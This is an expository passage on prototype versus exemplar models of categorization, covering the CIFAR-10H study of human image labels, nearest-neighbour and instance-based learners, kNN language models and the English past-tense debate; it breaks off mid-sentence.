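Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) report the largest comparison of this kind in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models*. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Usually 50,000 of the photographs are used to train a network and the other 10,000 to test it. The researchers asked 2,570 people online to each choose one of the ten labels for 200 of the test photographs. The data set, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, or about 51 for each photograph.

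The photographs are 32 pixels wide, and some are ambiguous even when enlarged. People chose the official label 95% of the time and agreed unanimously on about a third of the photographs. They most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and automobiles with trucks. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each label, so the ambiguous photographs are the most informative, but there are few of them. When the researchers divided the photographs into three groups by how much people disagreed, about 8,800 fell in the lowest group, 1,000 in the middle and 200 in the highest.

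Unlike the rock experiments, this study could not control which examples people learned from, because the participants had known what birds and trucks were for years. The models' "exemplars" are CIFAR-10 photographs, which stand in for the birds and trucks people had seen elsewhere. The study can therefore test whether people's choices follow the overall shape of a category, but not whether someone used a memory of a particular bird.

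### Five sets of features and five models

Battleday and colleagues compared five ways of turning a photograph into a list of numbers. The simplest used the raw pixel values. Another, histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), was designed by hand and records the directions of edges in each small patch of the image. The other three used neural networks. BiGAN was trained to generate images without category labels. AlexNet and DenseNet were trained to classify the 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 training photographs, and they classified 82% and 93% of the test photographs correctly, respectively.

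All the models turn squared distance into similarity with an exponential curve. For a photograph with feature values *y*ₖ, its similarity to a category *C* is:

$$S_{\text{prototype}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k c_k\,(y_k-\mu_k)^2\Big) \qquad S_{\text{exemplar}}=\sum_{x\in C}\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_k w_k\,(y_k-x_k)^2\Big)$$

Here *μ* is the average of the category's members, *x* is a single member, *c*ₖ and *w*ₖ set how much each dimension counts, and *β* is the sensitivity. A choice rule with the exponent γ, like the one in the generalized context model, then turns the ten similarities into probabilities. The models differ in what they store and how freely they can reweight the dimensions.

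| Model | What it stores for each category | Weights fitted to people's choices | Parameters with DenseNet's 456 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic prototype | The average | None | 1 |
| Linear prototype | The average | One per dimension | 457 |
| Quadratic prototype | The average | One per dimension for each category | 4,561 |
| Exemplar without attention | All 1,000 members | None | 2 |
| Exemplar with attention | All 1,000 members | One per dimension | 458 |

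The researchers fitted the parameters by cross-validation and reported the better of the two exemplar models for each set of features.

The features mattered much more than the model. Every model fitted people's choices poorly with pixels, HOG or BiGAN, while the flexible models fitted them well with AlexNet or DenseNet. Only AlexNet and DenseNet were trained on category labels. The number of dimensions does not explain the difference in fit, because HOG and DenseNet have similar numbers. Nor does the type of network, because BiGAN uses the same kind of layers as AlexNet.

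With any given set of features, the linear and quadratic prototype models fit people's labels about as well as the exemplar model. This was unexpected, since exemplar models had usually fit laboratory data better and this one could compare each photograph with 1,000 members of every category. With DenseNet features, both the quadratic prototype model and the exemplar model also predicted people's choices better than DenseNet's own output did, mainly on the ambiguous photographs. The best prototype model scored 3% better than the network and 2% better than the exemplar model at predicting the second most common label.

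The quadratic model has about ten times as many parameters as the exemplar model with attention. Battleday and colleagues did not try exemplar models as flexible as the quadratic one because the computation would have taken too long. The linear prototype model is a fairer comparison because it has almost the same number of parameters as the exemplar model with attention, and it also performed about as well.

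As with the generalized context model, low sensitivity and a high γ can make this exemplar model behave like a prototype model. With squared distances the match can be almost exact, because a photograph's average squared distance from the members of a category equals its squared distance from the category's average, plus a constant that measures the category's spread. If the categories are about equally spread out, the exemplar model with attention should at least be able to match the linear prototype model. The tie is evidence that the exemplar model's extra flexibility did little to improve its predictions of people's choices, but it isn't evidence that people store averages.

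### From a narrow exemplar win to a tie

The same three researchers had reached slightly different conclusions in two earlier papers. In *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) analysed 302,778 judgments of whether a photograph showed a bird or a plane. An exemplar model with attention weights fitted best overall, but several prototype models were nearly as good. All these models came close to the limit set by how well half the participants predicted the other half.

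Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) wrote in the abstract of *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, a preprint on the ten categories, that the better features allowed prototype models to "outperform" exemplar models. Their results were less clear-cut, because although the best model for each set of features was a prototype model, the two types did about equally well on average. The preprint also tested more kinds of prototype model than exemplar model, which gave prototypes more chances to come first. By 2020 the researchers claimed only that the two types were comparable. That is the safer reading, since the winner changed between papers and the differences stayed small.

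### Why extra dimensions help a prototype model

To find out why the exemplar advantage had disappeared, Battleday and colleagues ran a simulation with artificial categories. Each category was a single cloud of points in the simpler cases and two clouds, which could be far apart, in the more complex ones. They generated 300 sets of categories for each level of complexity and number of dimensions. They trained a classic prototype model and an exemplar model with adjustable sensitivity on varying numbers of points, then tested both on new points.

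When the categories were complex and had few dimensions, the exemplar model did better than the prototype model, and its lead grew with the number of training points. Most laboratory studies that strongly favoured exemplar models used categories of this kind. With many dimensions and plenty of training points, the two models did equally well, even on complex categories.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose categories A and B each have two clouds of points, and each coordinate of a cloud's centre is random, with mean 0 and variance 1. In 100 dimensions, the squared distance between any two centres is about 200. Category A's average lies halfway between its own two centres, at a squared distance of about 50 from each, and about 150 from each of B's centres. If the points in each cloud scatter around its centre with a variance of 1 in each dimension, the scatter typically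 changes the gap of 100 between these squared distances by only about 20. Almost every point is therefore closer to its own category's average than to the other category's, even though both averages lie in the empty space between clouds.

In one dimension, the corresponding squared distances average 0.5 and 1.5, but they vary so much that these averages are a poor guide. One category's clouds often fall on either side of the other's, like the short and tall birds in the earlier example. A model that stores only each category's average then makes many mistakes that an exemplar model can avoid.

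The simulation makes the tie on photographs less surprising but does not fully explain it. The simulation measured how often the models were correct, whereas the study of photographs measured how well they predicted people's choices. The calculation also assumes that the dimensions vary independently. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, but neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so it has far fewer independent dimensions.

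### Features trained to separate the categories

A less interesting explanation for the prototype models' success with AlexNet and DenseNet is that training pushes these networks to make categories linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide any two of them, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The final layer of a standard classifier scores each category by a weighted sum of the features, so its boundary between any two categories is flat. Training therefore pushes the earlier layers to produce features that let such a boundary separate the categories.

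The linear prototype model also draws flat boundaries. To choose between A and B, it compares the photograph's weighted squared distances from the two averages, and the squared feature values cancel:

$$\sum_k c_k(y_k-\mu_{Bk})^2-\sum_k c_k(y_k-\mu_{Ak})^2=2\sum_k c_k(\mu_{Ak}-\mu_{Bk})\,y_k+\text{constant}$$

The result is a weighted sum of the features, as in the network's final layer, so the network has already arranged the photographs in a way that suits such a model.

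Suppose one category is the five birds, with heights of 10, 12, 14, 180 and 184 centimetres, and the other is three dogs, with heights of 50, 60 and 70. The average bird is 80 centimetres tall and the average dog 60, so a prototype model based on height misclassifies the 12-centimetre bird as a dog. A network trained on the labels could replace height with a new feature, the distance of each height from 97 centimetres. The birds then have values from 83 to 87 and the dogs from 27 to 47. The prototype model now classifies all eight animals correctly, because the network has learned a feature that gives very short and very tall animals similar values.

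The data on birds and planes hint at this effect. The simplest prototype model, which had only one adjustable parameter, fitted people's choices better with each successive layer of AlexNet. Its log-likelihood, where higher is better, rose from about −199,700 in the first layer to −173,400 in the third. Battleday and colleagues attribute such gains partly to the network's training, which separates the categories more in the deeper layers. They acknowledge that features from a classifier should favour prototypes, but reply that people often disagreed with the labels the network had learned, so predicting their choices was not trivial. They also present the result as proof that there are features that allow simple boundaries to account for people's choices. That claim is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the claim that people use such features.

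In the 2020 paper, Battleday and colleagues add that flexible prototype models also tied with the exemplar model on pixels and HOG features, which nobody had designed to make categories linearly separable. So a tie can occur without training on labels. But none of the models fitted people's judgments well with those features, and two models can tie simply because the features leave out most of what people respond to. Answering the objection would take features that come from training without labels and still let the models fit people's judgments well. BiGAN's features came from training without labels, but the models didn't fit well with them.

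### Learning the features and the categories together

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to let each model learn features that suit it. In *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) replaced the final layer of an image classifier with a set of points, or centres, for each category. The network classified a photograph by its summed similarity to each category's centres, and training adjusted the centres and features together. The network was a prototype model when it had one centre per category and an exemplar model when it had 5,000, one for each training photograph in the category. The researchers also tried numbers in between.

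They trained the networks only on the official CIFAR-10 labels, then compared the output probabilities with people's choices in CIFAR-10H. The table gives results for two network designs, All-CNN and ResNet, averaged over ten training runs. The prototype row is for the simplest version, which weights all dimensions equally. The error measures how far a network's probabilities are from people's choices, so lower is better.

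| Final layer | All-CNN accuracy | All-CNN error | ResNet accuracy | ResNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 92.3% | 0.78 | 90.3% | 0.88 |
| One centre per category | 92.3% | 0.55 | 90.3% | 0.72 |
| Best intermediate number | 92.5% | 0.45 | 90.4% | 0.72 |
| 5,000 centres per category | 92.1% | 0.57 | 90.2% | 0.74 |

Models with one centre per category and models with 5,000 gave similar results. With All-CNN features, about 10 centres per category fitted people's labels best, while accuracy peaked at about 25. The All-CNN result favours models that store several clusters per category, like SUSTAIN. With ResNet features, intermediate numbers of centres did no better than one.

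The networks with 5,000 centres are exemplar models only in a loose sense. Each centre starts where the untrained network places one training photograph, but training then moves the centre and changes the features, so the centre need not still represent that photograph. The experiment therefore tests how many points a category needs, and provides little evidence about whether particular examples need to stay in memory.

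The error measure also depends heavily on the network's confidence. Suppose 60% of people call a photograph a dog and 40% call it a cat. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 has an error of 1.85, and one that gives it 0.70 has an error of 0.70, although both would answer "dog". The networks with centres may have beaten the standard classifiers partly because they were less overconfident. Across 90 All-CNN networks, Singh and colleagues found almost no relation between accuracy and fit to people.

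### Training networks on human similarity

Craig Sanders and Robert Nosofsky doubted that features taken from a classifier are close enough to the ones people use. In *Training Deep Networks to Construct a Psychological Feature Space* (2020), they further trained a network that had learned to classify everyday objects, so that it would predict where rocks belong in a feature space based on human similarity judgments. They trained it on 180 images, used 90 others to choose between versions, and tested it on another 90. For the test images, the averaged predictions of ten such networks accounted for 77% of the variation in the rocks' positions.

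They then taught 125 people to classify ten types of rock from two examples each and tested them on both old and new images. They fitted the generalized context model to the answers with sensitivity as its only free parameter. The model accounted for 89.7% of the variation in people's answers when the rocks' positions came directly from similarity judgments of the same rocks, and 88.2% when the networks predicted the positions. It accounted for 78.1% when it used 2,048 features taken straight from the original classifier, and reweighting those features to match earlier similarity judgments raised this only to 79.7%.

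These results confirm that a model's fit depends heavily on its features, but they do not directly compare prototype and exemplar models, because Sanders and Nosofsky fitted only an exemplar model. They also do not show that AlexNet and DenseNet features were unsuitable for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Those networks had trained on the same ten categories that people were choosing between, whereas Sanders and Nosofsky started from a classifier that had not learned to classify rocks. Sanders and Nosofsky accept that a network trained directly on the types of rock might have done better.

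All these comparisons used older networks, and newer ones could provide a better test of whether training on labels explains the prototype models' success. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026), a comparison of brains and networks, uses features from DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and DreamSim, whose developers adjusted it to match human similarity judgments. DINOv2 distinguishes object categories well, although its features passed a screening test for only three of 15 attributes, including animacy and real-world size. If prototype and exemplar models both fit the CIFAR-10H judgments well using DINOv2's features and still tied, training on labels could not be the reason. If the exemplar model fit better, the earlier tie would seem more likely to result from how AlexNet and DenseNet learned their features.

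## Do programs that keep their training examples generalize?

Computer scientists were studying programs that classify by stored examples more than a decade before Medin and Schaffer's context model. Researchers can know exactly what such a program has stored, which they can't with a person. They can test the program on new items, delete some of its stored examples, and test it again.

The simplest such program uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new item the label of the most similar stored item. In *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, Cover and Hart (1967) proved that, with unlimited examples, the rule's error rate is at most twice the lowest that any method could achieve.

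### Why copying the nearest label works

The lowest possible error is often above zero because items with the same features can belong to different categories. Suppose a program knows only an animal's height and weight, and 90% of the animals with a certain height and weight are dogs while 10% are wolves. The best it can do for those animals is always answer "dog", which is wrong 10% of the time.

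With unlimited examples, the store will contain an animal with almost exactly these measurements. The stored animal and the new one each have a 90% chance of being a dog, and the rule is wrong when one is a dog and the other is a wolf. The chance that the stored animal is the dog and the new one is the wolf is 9% (0.9 × 0.1), and the chance of the reverse is also 9%. The rule is therefore wrong 18% of the time, a little less than twice the minimum of 10%.

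For two categories, the general result is:

$$R^{*}\;\le\;R_{\text{NN}}\;\le\;2R^{*}(1-R^{*})$$

Here *R*\* is the lowest possible error, averaged over all items, and *R*ₙₙ is the error of the nearest-neighbour rule with unlimited data. If the categories never overlap, both are zero.

Letting several neighbours vote reduces the error further. In the example, a majority of three neighbours would be wrong about 12% of the time. In the lecture notes *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Bloch (2020) explains that the error approaches the minimum as the number of stored examples grows, if the number of voters also keeps growing, but more slowly. He also warns against choosing the number of voters by accuracy on the training examples. With one voter, every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero even if the labels are random.

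With a limited number of examples, the nearest neighbour may be too far away to be informative. The problem gets worse quickly as features are added. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and a program needs one example in every cell 0.1 wide, it needs 10 examples for one feature, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten.

The features also have to suit the category. *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) gives the example of learning which numbers are even when the only feature is the number itself. A program that had stored every whole number from 1 to 100 except 37, each with its correct label, would copy the label of 36 or 38 and wrongly label 37 as even. Storing 37 would fix this error only by giving the program another answer to recall.

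### Which examples are worth keeping

Aha and colleagues were partly inspired by exemplar models in psychology. They compared three versions of a program to find out how many examples it could discard without losing accuracy.

IB1 is the nearest-neighbour rule with a few practical additions. It stores every training item and rescales each feature to the same range, so that a feature measured in large numbers does not dominate the distances between items.

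IB2 stores an item only if the items already in memory would have misclassified it. Suppose numbers below 50 belong to A and the rest to B, and the program has stored 10 as an A and 80 as a B. If it is next given 20, the nearest stored number is 10, which gives the right answer, so it discards 20. If it is then given 48, the nearest is 80, which gives the wrong answer, so it stores 48. It would now misclassify 55, because 48 is closer than 80, so it stores 55 too when given it. The boundary between its answers has moved from 45 to 64 and then to 51.5. IB2 therefore tends to keep borderline items, which are unlike a prototype.

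IB2 also keeps errors in the data. A mislabelled item usually has a different label from its neighbours, so IB2 stores it and then misclassifies other items because of it. In one test with 250 training items and random errors in 10% of the feature values, IB2 stored 76 items, 20 of which contained errors.

For each training item it saves, IB3 records how often that item would have classified later training items correctly, and compares this accuracy with how common the item's category is. IB3 starts using the item to classify if its accuracy is reliably higher than the category's frequency, and drops it if its accuracy is reliably lower. IB3 accepted one item that classified correctly only 46% of the time, because its category made up just 12% of the data. In the test with 250 items, IB3 used 25 for classification, none of which contained errors. These items tended to be further from the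 boundary than those IB2 kept.

The table gives each program's accuracy on new items from six databases and, in brackets, the percentage of training items it stored. C4 learns a decision tree, a branching series of questions about an item's features.

| Database | IB1 (stores 100%) | IB2 | IB3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of US representatives, from their votes | 91.8% | 90.9% (11.1%) | 91.6% (7.4%) | 95.5% |
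| Site of primary tumour | 34.7% | 32.9% (71.3%) | 38.6% (16.4%) | 37.8% |
| Digits on a faulty display | 70.5% | 62.4% (41.5%) | 71.7% (28.7%) | 68.3% |
| Artificial waveforms | 75.2% | 69.6% (32.5%) | 73.8% (14.6%) | 70.7% |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7% | 71.4% (30.4%) | 78.0% (7.7%) | 75.5% |
| Heart disease, Hungary | 58.7% | 55.9% (36.0%) | 80.5% (7.5%) | 78.2% |

Programs that store examples can generalize about as well as a decision tree, which extracts explicit questions from the examples. IB3 beat the decision tree on five of the six databases, though sometimes narrowly. Storing more examples did not always improve accuracy. On the Hungarian data, IB3 used about 19 of the 250 patients and was far more accurate than IB1, which used all of them.

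IB3 kept those 19 patients because they predicted the diagnoses of others well, so its small store also reflects information about patients whose records it no longer has. Like attention weights in an exemplar model, this selection adds general information to a system that stores only particular items.

All three programs do badly when many features are irrelevant, because they give every feature equal weight. IB3 also can't tell an error from a genuine category member with few others like it, as Aha and colleagues acknowledge.

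### When a stored answer needs changing

A classifier can copy a stored example's label unchanged, but a stored solution to a more complicated problem rarely fits a new problem exactly. Case-based reasoning is a method for reusing such solutions. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described it as a cycle of four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it fails, and retain the result as a new case.

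CHEF, a program that Kristian Hammond wrote in the 1980s to plan Szechwan recipes, goes through all four steps of case-based reasoning. When asked for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, it retrieves a recipe for beef with green beans and reuses it with broccoli in place of the beans. When it simulates the cooking, the beef gives off liquid and the broccoli goes soggy. It revises the recipe to fry the beef and broccoli separately, and retains the new version.

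The old recipe includes a step for frying beef and beans together, but not the facts needed for this repair, that meat releases liquid and that liquid spoils crisp vegetables. Hammond supplied those facts separately. His *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* describes how CHEF works out what caused a failure and uses that explanation to choose a repair. According to teaching slides from the University of Auckland, CHEF also uses the knowledge that snow peas and broccoli are crisp green vegetables, while spinach and bok choy are leafy ones. These categories let CHEF anticipate the same problem when someone asks for chicken with snow peas.

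CHEF can therefore produce good recipes it has never stored, but much of that ability comes from general knowledge of cooking, so its success doesn't show that stored recipes alone would have been enough.

### Deleting exceptions from language data

IB3's results suggest that a program should forget items that disagree with their neighbours. Language is a difficult case for this advice because it has many exceptions that are not errors. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* (Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel, 1999) tested the advice on four tasks, each with between 24,000 and just over a million examples.

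The first task was to pronounce a letter given the three letters on either side. The second was to label words in a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on. The third was to decide what a phrase modifies. In "he eats pizza with a fork", "with a fork" describes the eating, but in "he eats pizza with anchovies", "with anchovies" describes the pizza. The fourth was to find simple noun phrases.

The program stored every training example and used a nearest-neighbour rule. It weighted each feature by how much knowing that feature reduced uncertainty about the answer, and this weighting consistently worked better than equal weights.

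The researchers then deleted between 1% and 50% of the examples and measured accuracy on new ones. They chose which examples to delete either by typicality, which compares an example's similarity to its own category with its similarity to everything else, or by how well an example predicted the categories of its closest neighbours. The table shows the largest deletion they tried before accuracy fell reliably. "None" means that deleting even 1% lowered accuracy.

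| Task | Least typical | Most typical | Worst predictors | Best predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation | None | None | None | None |
| Word classes | None | 10% | None | 5% |
| What a phrase modifies | 2% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Noun phrases | None | None | 30% | 10% |

Deleting exceptions never helped, and it generally did more harm than deleting ordinary examples. The noun-phrase task is a partial counterexample, because the program could lose 30% of the worst predictors without reliable harm. Some of the early losses may also be small, since the pronunciation task had about 67,000 test items and even a slight drop would be statistically reliable.

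Daelemans and colleagues attribute the result to how exceptions cluster. An exception to the general pattern can be the best guide to a few similar words. For example, the "c" in "cello" has an unusual sound for English, so a program might delete the word as an oddity. But the same sound occurs in "cellist", which a program can get right if it has kept "cello".

Exact recall could not have helped much in the phrase task. In one of its test sets, only 5% of the items also occurred in training, and most differed from every training item in at least two of the four words.

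These results probably conflict with IB3's because the data differ. A wrong diagnosis is no use for diagnosing other patients, so dropping it helps. In language, an odd example may be an error or part of a small family, and the researchers' measures could not reliably tell which. People find this hard too. Experts who saw only the four words the program used agreed with the official answer on what a phrase modifies 88% of the time.

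Royal Skousen's analogical modelling, developed in the 1980s, is a related approach that learns no feature weights in advance. For each new item, it takes every combination of the item's features and groups the stored examples that share that combination. It discards any group in which the closer matches to the new item behave differently from the rest, and predicts from the groups that remain. It can therefore follow a broad pattern for one word and a few close neighbours for another. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each added feature.

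### Giving a language model a store of examples

All these programs depend on features that a researcher chose. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) instead took features from a neural network. They ran a trained language model over its training text once more. At each position, they stored the network's internal representation of the preceding text, a list of 1,024 numbers, and the next token.

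To predict the next token in a new text, the system finds the 1,024 stored passages whose representations are closest to that of the new text. Each counts towards the token that followed it, by an amount that falls exponentially with squared distance:

$$p_{\text{store}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\sum_{i\,:\,v_i=y}e^{-d(k_i,\,f(x))} \qquad\qquad p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{store}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{network}}(y\mid x)$$

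Here *f*(*x*) is the representation of the new text, *k*ᵢ is a stored representation and *v*ᵢ is the token that followed it. The first formula is very close to the generalized context model, with possible next tokens as the categories. The second mixes the result with the network's own prediction. On Wikipedia text, the best weight *λ* for the store was 0.25.

The table reports perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each token. At a perplexity of 16, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Figures are comparable only within the same test.

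| Test | Training text | Text in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | None | 18.65 |
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | The same text | 16.12 |
| Larger Wikipedia set | 100 million tokens | None | 19.59 |
| Larger Wikipedia set | 3 billion tokens | None | 15.17 |
| Larger Wikipedia set | 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |
| Books | Wikipedia | None | 34.84 |
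| Books | Wikipedia | Books | 20.47 |
| Books | Books | None | 11.89 |

In the first test, the store contained only text that the network had trained on, yet it improved predictions on new text. The network had learned to represent similar passages similarly, but it had not learned all the information in them that helps predict the next token. A store that matched short strings of words instead of the network's representations lowered perplexity by only about 0.2.

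In the second test, a network trained on 100 million tokens and given access to a store of 3 billion did better than a network trained on all 3 billion. Both networks had 247 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The result may not hold for larger networks, which might learn more from the extra text.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether a network could replace the store by memorizing the text in its weights. They trained one without dropout, which discourages memorization by randomly switching off units. This network learned to predict every training token perfectly, but its perplexity on held-out text was 28.59, compared with 17.96 for the ordinary network. Mixing its predictions with the ordinary network's improved perplexity by only 0.1, whereas adding the store improved it by 1.9. Memorizing all of the same text was therefore much less useful when it distorted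 the representations used for comparison. A network might still benefit from memorizing rare examples in its weights during ordinary training.

Some of the store's successes were close to recall. One test passage, about Gallipoli, matched a stored one almost word for word, and the store gave the correct next word a probability of 0.995, compared with the network's 0.025. Another test passage, about a singer's operatic debut, broke off after "Bizet's". The store gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624, compared with the network's 0.167, partly because it held a passage about operas that Mahler had brought to a theatre. The two passages were not closely alike, but the stored one contained the fact needed to complete the new one. Both kinds of success lower perplexity, so perplexity alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

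Khandelwal and colleagues thought that the store helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. But *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) reports that the store mainly improves predictions of frequent tokens and does not improve predictions of rare ones. The two findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish rare passages from rare next tokens, since a store may be good at finding unusual passages and still help mostly with common words. In another of the 2019 examples, a distinctive sentence about a New Zealand rugby team helped the system predict the common word "development".

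Keeping every example separately lets researchers see which ones contributed to a prediction. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a store of separate examples to trace a model's output back to particular tokens in its source text. But according to *MLP Memory* (2025), such a store takes up nearly 500 gigabytes for WikiText-103, even with a small version of GPT-2. *MLP Memory* replaces it with a compact network trained to reproduce the store's predictions. Like Ashby and Rosedahl's connection model, this network approximates the result of comparing a new item with many examples without keeping the examples as separate records.

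## What did the English past-tense debate show about memorized exceptions and general rules?

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding *-ed*, as in "walked", but speakers have to memorize "went" because they can't predict it from "go". They can also form the past tense of verbs they have never heard. When experimenters show children a picture of a man who is "ricking" and ask what he did yesterday, the children usually answer "ricked". Since the 1980s, psychologists and linguists have argued over whether these abilities need two mechanisms, a memory for words and a general rule, or whether a single neural network can provide both.

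Children's mistakes were an important part of the evidence. Many young children say "went" correctly at first, later say "goed" some of the time, and eventually go back to "went". Psychologists call this U-shaped learning, because accuracy falls and then recovers. Adults don't say "goed", so children must get the form from the pattern of other verbs. The dip in accuracy is usually small. Gary Marcus and colleagues estimated in 1992 that a typical child makes this kind of error on about 2.5% of irregular past tenses, so a child who says "goed" still says "went" most of the time.

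Regular and irregular verbs also differ in frequency. Type frequency counts how many different verbs follow a pattern, and token frequency counts every use of each verb. McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002) reports that the regular pattern covers 86% of the 1,000 most common verbs, so its type frequency is high. But "go", "come" and "have" are irregular and have very high token frequencies. A child therefore hears "went" often enough to memorize it, and hears *-ed* on enough different verbs to treat it as general.

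### A network without rules

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned to turn the sounds of a verb's stem into those of its past tense. It represented each word as overlapping groups of three sounds, so "help" became start-h-e, h-e-l, e-l-p and l-p-end. The network's units stood for features of these groups. One unit might respond to any word that ends in a sound like "l" followed by a voiceless sound like "p" (one made without vibrating the vocal cords). Every input unit was connected to every output unit.

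During training, if an output unit was off when it should have been on, the network slightly increased that unit's weights from the active input units. If the unit was wrongly on, the network reduced those weights, and if the unit was correct, the network left them unchanged.

A simplified example with invented weights shows how a network can accommodate exceptions. Suppose one output unit keeps the stem's vowel unchanged if its total input is above 0. It gets +1 for any verb, −1.5 if the verb ends in "-eep", and another +1 if "b" comes before the "ee". "Help" gets 1 and keeps its vowel. "Keep" gets −0.5, so its vowel changes, while "beep" gets 0.5 and keeps its vowel. Another output unit adds a final "t" sound to all three verbs because they end in voiceless sounds. The network therefore produces "helped", "kept" and "beeped", and it would turn the invented verb "fleep" into "flept".

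Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through these, they added 410 verbs, about four fifths of them regular, and continued for another 190 passes. The network soon began adding regular endings to irregular verbs, so its accuracy on them dropped and then recovered, reproducing the U-shaped curve. When tested on 72 regular verbs that it had not trained on, it got about two thirds right.

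### What Pinker and Prince objected to

In their 1988 reply, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected, among other things, that the network failed on verbs that a rule would handle correctly. A rule copies the whole stem and adds an ending, whatever the stem sounds like. The network had to rebuild the stem from learned connections, and it sometimes produced bizarre forms, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail". It had particular trouble with unusual stems, such as the invented verb "ploamph".

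They also objected that the U-shaped curve came from the training schedule. The share of regular verbs in the training set had jumped from a fifth to about four fifths in a single step, and they found no such jump in children's vocabularies around the time errors like "goed" begin. The network also received only sounds, so it had to give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although English has "rang" and "wrung".

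This network's problems with copying stems and with words that sound alike are serious, but they don't rule out networks with more layers or with information about meaning. The objection about the schedule means that the network's dip is poor evidence about why children have one.

### A memory for exceptions and a rule for the rest

Pinker and his colleagues proposed a dual-route theory. To form a past tense, a speaker looks in memory for an irregular form, such as "went", and uses it if there is one. Otherwise, the speaker applies the rule and adds *-ed*.

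In this theory, memory links similar verbs, so it can produce new past tenses as well as recall stored ones. For example, people sometimes say "brang" for "brought", or offer "splung" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling". This route works rather like an exemplar model. The rule requires only that a word be a verb, so it should work equally well for every stem, whatever the stem means or resembles. The theory also allows for one route to be damaged while the other stays intact.

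McClelland and Patterson compared these predictions with the evidence and argued that a single network explained it better. Marcus and colleagues had reported that one child, Adam, went from never marking regular past tenses to marking 100% of them within three months, which would be consistent with suddenly discovering a rule. But the 100% figure came from only eight observations, and over a six-month window in the same records, his rate rose from 24% to 44%. Gradual improvement does not refute the rule, because a child might know it and apply it unreliably, but it removes one reason for thinking that the child had discovered one.

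Meaning seems to matter too. Michael Ramscar gave people the invented verb "frink" in different contexts. When the context suggested something like drinking, people typically gave "frank" as the past tense, but they used "frinked" more often when it suggested something like blinking. If people were applying a rule that ignores meaning, the context should not have affected their answers.

Some evidence from brain damage had seemed to support two routes. One patient produced 69% of irregular past tenses correctly, but only 20% of regular ones and 5% of those for invented verbs. However, regular past tenses tend to end in longer clusters of consonants, which are harder to say. Patterson, McClelland and others found ten patients who also did better on irregular verbs, getting 37% right compared with 20% of regular ones. When the researchers used irregular and regular verbs that were equally complex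 to pronounce, the advantage disappeared, and the patients got 26% of the irregular verbs and 29% of the regular ones right. The original difference may therefore have come from pronunciation.

### Most exceptions are partly regular

McClelland and Patterson's best argument is that most exceptions are partly regular. "Kept" has the same final "t" as "helped", and only its vowel is unusual. "Told" and "said" also end in the regular "d". Of the 181 irregular verbs that Pinker and Prince listed, 59% have a past tense ending in "d" or "t", and most of the others keep the stem's consonants, as in "sing" and "sang". Only "be", "go" and verbs built from them, such as "undergo", have a past tense unrelated to the stem.

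A single network can use the same connections to produce the final "t" sound in "helped" and "kept", and also change the vowel in "kept". In the dual-route theory, memory supplies the whole of "kept", so the theory doesn't explain why so many exceptions look partly regular. A defender could answer that the resemblance comes from the history of English and that today's speakers need not use it. That would explain why these exceptions exist, but the network explanation has the advantage that the shared connections also make them easier to learn.

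The overlap also means that an exception need not be purely memorized. A network trained without "go" would have no other English verb from which to infer "went", but one trained without "keep" could still infer "kept" from verbs like "sleep", "creep" and "weep". Counterfactual memorization, the difference that training on an item makes to accuracy on that item, should therefore be very high for "went", lower for "kept" and close to zero for "walked".

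### How to learn rules of every size

The linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes proposed a third account, in which speakers learn many rules, some broad and some narrow. *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (2002) describes their Minimal Generalization Learner, a program that learns such rules.

The program starts with pairs such as "miss" and "missed" and writes a rule for each verb, such as adding "t" after the exact stem "miss". When two rules make the same change, the program compares their stems, starting from the sounds next to the change, and keeps only what they share. From "miss" and "press", it gets a rule that adds "t" after "s" when a certain type of vowel comes before it. Comparing that rule with the one for "laugh" produces a broader rule, which adds "t" after any voiceless fricative, a class of sounds that includes the endings of "laugh", "miss"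 and "wish". Each new rule is the narrowest one that covers both of the old ones, which explains the program's name.

Given enough verbs, the program also learns the general rule of adding "d" to any stem. To produce "missed" and "needed", it learns to adjust the ending's pronunciation using a list of sound sequences that English does not allow.

The program then rates its rules. A rule's scope is the number of training verbs it could apply to, and its hits are the verbs for which it gives the right answer. The program trusts a rule less if its scope is small:

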